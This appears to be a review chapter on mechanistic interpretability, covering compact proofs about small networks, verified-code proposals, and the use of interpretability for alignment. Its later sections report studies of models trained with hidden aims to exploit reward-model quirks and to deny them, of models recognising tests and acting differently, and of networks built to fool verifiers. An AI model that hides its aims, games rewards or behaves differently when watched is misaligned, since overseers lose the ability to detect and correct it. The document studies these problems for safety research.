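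Because the networks take in only a pixel's position, the researchers could draw the activation of every neuron as a picture too. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. They then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, some of these changes opened the mouth or closed one eye. In the trained network, every change distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

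The researchers tested whether the trained network was just as orderly and only seemed disordered because they had described its activations along the wrong axes. A standard rotation of the axes didn't reveal the missing order. They also changed all the weights together in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the neurons. The bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's did not.

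Both networks compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't favour one over the other. The experiment is therefore compatible with Mingard and colleagues' results. It also supports Furman's point that the mechanism matters even when the outputs are the same. But it is evidence against the claim that training finds the simplest mechanism, because a more orderly one existed for the same architecture and gradient descent didn't find it.

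However, drawing one skull is an unusual task because the training data included every pixel, so the network never had to generalize. Kumar and colleagues think that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent their symmetry once, but they did not test this. They also doubt that gradient descent itself is the cause. On Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures built on it. When earlier researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed picture, it also produced bloated networks.

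### Can training find the orderly network?

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the bred network's sparse wiring but replaced its other weights with random ones. Gradient descent then found partly symmetrical features. They also reduced a densely connected network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others. This made its features more orderly, while three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not. The number of layers also had to be right, and the best number differed from picture to picture.

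To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed a skull. A weight with no effect would pass this test, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the weights control meaningful features. The researchers' pictures of the neurons are better evidence. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with a vision-language model. The model bred a skull network in which changing the weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, but no weights neatly controlled the eyes or mouth.

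The difference in mechanism also affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley, who had both worked on the skull study, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They built networks by hand to compute the absolute value |x|, with a single weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. They then trained these networks on positive numbers only, repeatedly changing the slope and changing it back. The untrained negative side stayed much more accurate than in networks that had learned |x| from examples. But if the change in slope was too large, training could damage the shared mechanism too.

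Whether large language models are fractured is harder to establish. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have acquired one mechanism for adding anything, or it may have learned to cover more cases separately, and we can't tell which from its answers.

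Kumar and colleagues also cite the heuristics that researchers found in models doing arithmetic and in Othello-GPT. The Othello-GPT neuron with a rule for the single move A4 is a good example of a fractured mechanism. The arithmetic heuristics are a weaker example, because Feucht and colleagues found that the same neurons in Llama3.1-8b handle both ordinary sums and questions about dates and times. A fractured model would use separate neurons for each.

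## Proofs about a network drawn from its mechanism

If a network works by a simple mechanism, knowing the mechanism should let us prove things about the network without trying every input. The hand-built network for the equality task allowed such a proof because its second layer depended on only two sums. Since 2024, researchers have tried to write similar proofs for trained networks. These proofs also test the explanation of the mechanism, because a vague or mistaken explanation doesn't help shorten a proof.

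### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLPs. On average, a transformer answered correctly for 99.92 per cent of all possible lists.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and the order of the list hardly matters. It then copies what it attends to. For example, in the list 20, 50, 30, 49, the number 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49, and the other two get almost none. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this affects only the roughly 0.01 per cent of lists that contain nothing larger.

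Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network is right on at least a given share of lists. Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation with the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is the record of that calculation for a particular network. Since the record is much longer than the argument, they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

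The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the count of lists grows 64-fold with each number added to their length.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. The extreme cases are lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). To guarantee the answer for 12, 50, 30, 41, the proof only needs to check simpler lists such as 12, 50, 12, 41 and 30, 50, 30, 41. Because order hardly matters, Gross and colleagues could also assume the worst order instead of checking each one.

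Even shorter proofs use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. They assume that every number well below the largest is as harmful as the worst of them. If another number is too close to the largest, they count the list as an error. The table shows the average guarantee for networks trained on lists of four and of twenty numbers.

| Method of proof | Operations, four numbers | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, twenty numbers | Guaranteed accuracy |
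|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | not feasible |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Treat much smaller numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2²⁴ | 32.2% |

Checking every list of twenty numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof in the second row took less than two minutes.

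Shorter proofs generally guarantee less because they leave out more of what the network does. But among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, so it partly measures how well an explanation fits a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general way to judge whether an explanation is accurate and simple.

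### Bounding the noise

The network computes its attention scores with a product of four weight matrices. This product consists almost entirely of one pattern, the preference for larger numbers, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like random noise, but a proof must account for it because it could change an answer.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the noise left after they removed the main patterns changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so the noise is nearly harmless. However, finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid.

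The alternative is to limit the noise in each matrix separately and assume that the four combine in the worst way. This gives a limit of 43 with one measure of the noise in each matrix, and 2,732 with another that takes less computation. Noise of 2,732 could outweigh a difference of several hundred between two numbers, but the numbers only go up to 63. A better method reduced the limit to 97 without much computation. The last row of the table shows how little proofs of this kind could guarantee.

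Nobody has explained mechanistically why the errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists, and that the problem will get worse as errors pass through more layers. They suggest researchers might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume the noise is typical.

### Three accounts of group multiplication

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system of reversible operations like this a *group*. The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements, but disagreed about how the networks do it.

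Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. The clock algorithm is then a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Stander and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that each neuron deals with a coset, such as all rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. On this account, if the answer is not in that set, the neuron raises the scores of the rearrangements outside it, and many neurons together narrow down the answer.

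*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both accounts are incomplete. The first doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The second allows many choices of weights, some of which would work badly.

Their own account starts with five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The matrix for each rearrangement moves these vectors around in the same way as the rearrangement moves the five objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. If the inputs are x and y, the neurons together give a candidate answer z the score

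−Σ over pairs b, b′ of (b · Mb′) × ReLU(a · b − a · b′),

where a is a fixed vector and M is the matrix for what is left of z after undoing x and y. If the vectors have length 1, then b · Mb′ is 1 when M moves b′ onto b and −1/4 otherwise.

For the right answer, undoing x and y leaves the identity, so M leaves every vector in place. Then b · Mb′ = 1 only when b and b′ are the same, and the ReLU gives zero for those pairs. For a wrong answer, M moves some vectors onto different ones. Some of these pairs have a positive ReLU value, which lowers the score, so the right answer scores highest.

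The score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so if an idealized network of this kind is right on one input, it is right on all 14,400. Wu and colleagues could therefore prove its accuracy with a single run, and then bound how far the real network's scores differ from the idealized ones.

They tested this on 100 trained networks. Running a network on every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no useful guarantee for about half. A proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account.

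The failed proofs showed Wu and colleagues that they did not understand some of the networks. In many of these, the vector a was not the same for every pair, or some pairs were missing. For the 55 networks with neither irregularity, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues also prove that the weights connecting one input to a neuron have the new structure exactly when both earlier teams' descriptions hold, so both teams were partly right.

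Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account can't describe and found effects in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have counted against it.

A tight guarantee from a short proof is better evidence because it covers every input and limits the complexity of the explanation. A flexible alignment map can match a network to the wrong algorithm by acting as a lookup table, but a proof that relied on a table of every answer would not be short, since checking it would take about as long as running the network on every input. A poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement, and researchers may assume a worse case than necessary.

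### Unexplained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, looks for estimates of a network's accuracy instead of worst-case proofs. The estimates have to come from reasoning about the weights, not from running the network on examples. They should also be at least as accurate as estimates made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such methods.

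ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest network divides its inputs into six regions and computes a linear formula in each. From these formulas, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a few operations, whereas random testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. For the 32-parameter network, ARC could roughly match random testing only by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

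The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, and ARC found a clear role for five of them. Several compute the largest number so far with one position left out, which gives the second-largest number when that position holds the largest. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99 per cent accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its own. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and the small errors in ARC's descriptions add up.

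ARC thus had a better program for the task than the trained network, but could not explain how that network reached 95.3 per cent. For ARC, matching random testing on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough. Since language models can easily do the same tasks, ARC thinks understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

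### Networks written from a specification

Proofs are much easier when the network has a known design. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied 15 networks whose weights Claude had written from plain-language descriptions, without training. They proved 12 of them correct for every input in a stated range, in about a minute or less each. One of the 12 needed a correction first because a wrong constant had shifted every day of the week by one.

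One network checks the last digit of 16-digit card numbers, which is there to catch typing errors. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers, but the network's running totals have only 145 possible states, so the proof took 0.1 seconds. Another network finds shortest paths. It passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but the proof showed that it is correct only for distances up to 4,096. On a path with steps of length 1, it failed at step 4,097.

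The researchers also changed single weights to see whether tests would catch the resulting errors. Testing 20,000 random inputs missed 7.4 per cent of the changes that made a network incorrect, whereas the proof methods gave a definite answer in every case.

These proofs are short because the written networks have few active neurons and mostly use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. A network with the same architecture, trained in the ordinary way, never did better than chance on the card numbers, so the written network doesn't represent what training would find. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't certify any transformers, and they note that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for someone who only needs a stand-alone rule.

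### Replacing a network with verified code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a five-step plan for running verified programs in place of powerful neural networks. They consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify directly.

1. Train a network, because training is good at discovering algorithms.
2. Use AI to extract what the network has learned and turn it into ordinary code.
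3. Have people, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what the code must and must not do.
4. Use AI to search for a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. Run the code on hardware that refuses any program without a valid proof.

Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore rely on the checker even if they did not trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the code to be slower than the network, since the advantage of neural networks is that they can learn. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a related framework for "guaranteed safe AI", which Gross and colleagues cite as background to their own proofs.

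Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They argue that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find. This argument doesn't address whether a proof is short enough to use. For example, a proof exists for the networks that read twenty numbers, but checking every list would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

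Doubts about provably safe AI are older than this proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that such a proof would depend on assumptions about physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove that a system would keep its original goal, unless the system is a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computation. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could come too late. They suggest having another AI examine the network's weights instead.

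### When the extracted code is only approximate

Even for small transformers, extracted programs may match the network only approximately, and Huang and colleagues counted 90 per cent agreement as success. How much this matters for safety depends on whether people run the program or the network. If the program replaces the network, the proof is about the program, and a mismatch makes the system less capable without invalidating the proof. If the network stays in use, the proof must also bound every difference between the network and the program, which raises the problem of noise again.

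Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids the second situation only if the code can do nearly everything the network does. This is a long way off for language models, since the programs Hayes and colleagues obtained for attention heads could replace only a small share of a model's parameters.

### Properties that nobody can specify

All the successful proofs are about tasks with a precise definition of the right answer. Some safety properties are also easy to define, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But they also want machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety, and biochemical AI to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Nobody knows how to write a complete formal definition of safety in these cases.

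A proof does not protect against a mistake in the specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a network that computes an outdated tax schedule would get a certificate as readily as a correct one.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong property to prove. A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy allows errors on one list in twenty, and an attacker could choose those lists. If a single error could cause a disaster, the proof would have to rule out that error on every input the system might receive.

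### Rounding errors and the hardware

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the same network on a computer, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. The order in which a computer adds up a neuron's inputs can depend on the processor, the software and how many examples it processes at once.

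In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to fool *verifiers*, programs that try to prove properties of networks. The property they tested was that small changes to a picture of a handwritten digit never change how the network classifies it. They hid a sum like the one above inside a network and used its result to switch the network to wrong answers. One version of the network was right 98.11 per cent of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

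One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed a version of the network that gave wrong answers only at a different precision from the one the verifier used. Six of the ten missed another version, whose behavior depended on the order in which numbers were added. In the tests, that version gave wrong answers only when it ran on a graphics processor with one particular software library and processed one picture at a time.

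Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, and rounding errors in an ordinary network usually do far less harm. But Tegmark and Omohundro want their proofs to withstand adversaries who search for such gaps. Gross and colleagues left the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic to future work, although they expect that existing methods can handle it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues closed this gap for their written networks. They showed that in most of these networks the sums stay small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to give exact results whatever the order of addition, and they bounded the rounding error in the others. The certificates don't carry over to lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest-path network is wrong from the first step.

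Trained networks rarely have such convenient weights. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another way to prove things about the network that actually runs. It uses a set number of digits after the point and keeps rounding errors within known limits.

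## What readable programs would do for alignment

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. If a network ran a short program that people could read, they could predict its behaviour in untested situations, identify what it is aiming at, and perhaps change that aim. A network made of heuristics might have no single aim, and its behaviour on a new input would depend on which of its many rules applied. A network running a program nobody can read could be the most dangerous kind, because it could act competently in new situations, as general algorithms do, without anyone being able to read its aim.

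### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Gao and colleagues understood their bracket-counting circuit well enough to predict that long lists would make the model close too few brackets. Researchers rarely understand a language model in such detail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that decompiled transformers) tests whether a rougher understanding is enough to predict when a model will be wrong. The team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including judging whether a price lies between two numbers. They changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, for example by adding typos or replacing dollars with lira.

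Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with an algorithm that earlier research had matched to the model. In sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, the algorithm's key variable can be taken to record whether the answer is the first or second person named. Suppose a new sentence has names in another language, and the answer is the second person named.

1. The researchers use distributed alignment search on familiar sentences to locate the variable in the model's activations.
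2. They run the model on the new sentence and record the variable's value.
3. They insert this value into runs on several familiar sentences that the model gets right. In the sentence about Juana and Kristi, the model should now answer Kristi.
4. If the model gives the expected answer in most of these runs, it has probably computed the variable properly for the new sentence, so they predict that its answer there is right.

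They compared this with two common methods. One relies on the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on activations from right and wrong answers, usually taken at the end of the prompt. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, it shows the best of several versions.

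| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object: names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price between two numbers: different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts: different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions: distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
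| Following an instruction: prompt reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. It had this advantage only on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary price questions the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but counterfactual simulation scored higher when the currency was changed. Many features of the activations are associated with right answers on familiar inputs, but most of these associations fail on unfamiliar ones. The associations that still held were mostly in the parts that affect the answer.

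Algorithms that matched the network better generally predicted its errors better, but some variables in early layers had almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy and still predicted errors poorly. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They recommend choosing between equally good matches by how well each predicts the network's errors, which would also help expose spurious matches.

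The method predicts whether an answer is right, but not what the model will do when the answer is wrong. The improvement was also small where researchers knew little about the mechanism, as with the multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects that share only their format. Finally, the method requires a task with a known solution. Many safety questions, such as what a system would do if it could copy itself to another computer, concern situations for which nobody has written down the right algorithm.

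### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

Nobody knows the true aims of a commercial language model, so researchers can't check whether an audit of one has found them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore planted an aim in a model and had other researchers look for it. Companies often train language models using a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks, and it also began to exploit others described only in the documents. It had apparently learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than a separate habit for each quirk.

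Four teams investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had done. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. Their methods included *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed. Because this team lacked both the weights and the training data, the comparison doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

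Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test with an AI system as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. Further training taught them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to a version and use one other tool before it made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

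The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without examining the model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat assistant. Five other tools, which used the model's activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on versions trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any version, and a tool that pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

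The auditor caused some of the failures. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or had good evidence but drew no hypothesis from it. The tools also supplied fragments, such as a list of active features, rather than a procedure that leads from a situation to an action. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a readable program would add, but it shows that a partial view of a model's internals can be less useful than many well-chosen prompts.

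### When a model suspects a test

Prompts can reveal an aim only if the model behaves in an audit as it does elsewhere. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of new models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

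*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in one of these tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Another test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may therefore miss more of how it reaches its answers.

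Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model behaves differently because it considers whether it is in a test. In these audits, an AI investigator examines the model's internals, and another model scores from 1 to 10 how strongly those internals connect awareness of a test to something the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

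Researchers can measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal representations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic weakened representations related to being in a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Behavioural testing alone could not have provided this comparison, because the prompts were the same both times. But the experiment works only if researchers have found the right representations. If many small rules respond to different signs of a test, researchers may suppress some and miss others. In a readable program, they could look for every step that depends on whether the situation is a test.

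### Redirecting an internal search

In the 2022 essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, independent alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested a way to use interpretability to change a system's aim. The method is similar to changing the destination on a satellite navigation device. The device has a map, a destination and a search procedure that finds a route, and the driver can send the car somewhere else by changing only the destination.

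Wentworth proposes that researchers find the equivalent of the destination inside an AI system. They would then look for the system's own representation of what people want, such as the user's intention, and make that the target of the search. They would not have to define human wishes or train the system to care about them, because a capable system would already represent them as part of its knowledge of the world.

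The plan depends on three assumptions about the system's internal structure:

- The system chooses actions through a general search, and the target is separate from the search procedure. Wentworth expects this because solving a hard problem involves many smaller goals, and it is efficient to use one procedure for all of them.
- The system has a concept that closely matches what people mean by "what the user wants".
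- Researchers can identify both the target and the concept, and can write one in the place of the other without damaging anything else.

If a network chooses its actions by many narrow rules, the first assumption fails and there is nothing to redirect. The theorems about capable agents don't rule this out, because they don't show that an agent plans with its world model. The edits to Othello-GPT's board and the taxi network's position don't rule it out either, because they changed the represented state of the environment, whereas Wentworth wants to change the goal.

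A 2023 experiment by Ulisse Mini and colleagues comes closer. They studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and found eleven *channels*, grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze, that tracked the cheese. They could partly control where the network went by changing these channels. The goal could therefore be edited, but the network stored it redundantly and did not reliably follow the edited version. Training had also given the network other tendencies, such as heading for the top right corner, where the cheese had usually been.

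In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) say there is little research on which algorithms language models use. They propose starting with tasks for which computer scientists already know several search methods, such as finding a path between two points in a network. *Breadth-first search* examines every point one step away, then every point two steps away, while *depth-first search* follows one path to its end before trying another. The two methods visit points in different orders, so researchers could look for these orders in a model's activations. Even a clear result would only reveal a search for paths, but Wentworth needs a search that the system uses for everything.

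Redirecting a search also carries a risk that reading one does not. Like a parasite feature, an edit can act through a connection the system never uses and change the outputs that researchers check, while the old target might remain in control elsewhere. If the second assumption is slightly wrong, a capable search will optimize for the wrong concept as effectively as it would have for the right one.

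### How much understanding to aim for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the equivalent of a precise MRI scan for AI models. He set Anthropic a goal that by 2027 interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models. He mainly argues that training could produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anybody intending it, and that such a model would also hide the tendency. He thinks nobody can stop the technology but people can influence the order in which things happen, so interpretability should mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

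A method can be needed without being feasible, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress the workings of a large model, which takes up about a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also argue that years of well-funded research have produced little of practical use. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, finding and controlling patterns of activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, without tracing the neurons and connections behind them.

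Alignment may not require compressing the whole model. Most of what a language model has learned, such as the rules of cricket, is irrelevant to whether it deceives people, so an explanation of one kind of decision could be short even if a complete explanation could not. Large models can have compact mechanisms. Llama3.1-8b, for example, uses 28 neurons to add numbers and months. But addition is an exact operation with a known answer, and researchers don't know whether deception has its own mechanism or draws on most of what a model has learned about people.

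Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has also become more sceptical. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that current methods leave too much of a model unexplained to rule out deception. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence of deception, but researchers might fail to find one only because they looked in the wrong place. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, and recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

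Several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail in different circumstances. A model that recognizes tests could defeat every behavioural safeguard at once, so a method that does not depend on the model's cooperation is more useful than we would expect from its error rate alone. This is a reason to invest more in interpretability, and Nanda could accept it, but it does not show that interpretability can become reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

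Nanda's team reached a similar position through its own experiments. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data, and it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures success on a task with a checkable result. Without such a task, researchers can easily persuade themselves that they understand a network when they don't.

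Simple probes, however, need labelled examples, which nobody can provide for an aim that nobody has thought of. They can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as they did in an experiment by Huang, Tao and colleagues, where more detailed knowledge of the mechanism gave better predictions. That experiment partly supports both sides, because it met the pragmatic standard of success on a measurable task by using variables from research that had set out to identify algorithms. Geiger and colleagues, who approach the subject from philosophy, likewise recommend studying computation and representation in connection with generalization and prediction.

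So far the evidence favours the sceptics on complete reverse engineering. ARC understands only part of a network with 432 parameters, and the programs for attention heads replace only a small share of a language model. Safety may not require a complete account, though. Researchers trying to catch many problems can use any method that finds some of them. But to show that a model has no hidden aim, they would have to account for everything in it that could influence the relevant decisions, which no pragmatic method yet comes close to doing.

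### A program can be readable and still too long

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' longest translation has 16 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about six months, and the reader would probably still not realize that the program finds the most frequent letter in a string. The three-line version makes this obvious, but it was possible only because almost everything in the long version was unnecessary. A language model has learned to do far more than count letters, so most of the lines in a long program for it might be necessary.

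People could use a readable program without understanding all of it. When code is too long to read in full, programmers routinely search for every line that uses a certain variable. If one variable recorded whether the model was being tested, researchers could trace each decision that depends on it. This requires the variable to have a recognizable meaning, and a list of a million heuristics might contain no such variable even if each heuristic were clear.

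Another AI system could read the program and summarize it, but people would then have to trust the summary. A proof could remove the need for trust, but only for properties that have an exact definition. Deception doesn't have one, so for the most important aims, such as detecting deception, people would have to test the summary's predictions against the model's behavior.
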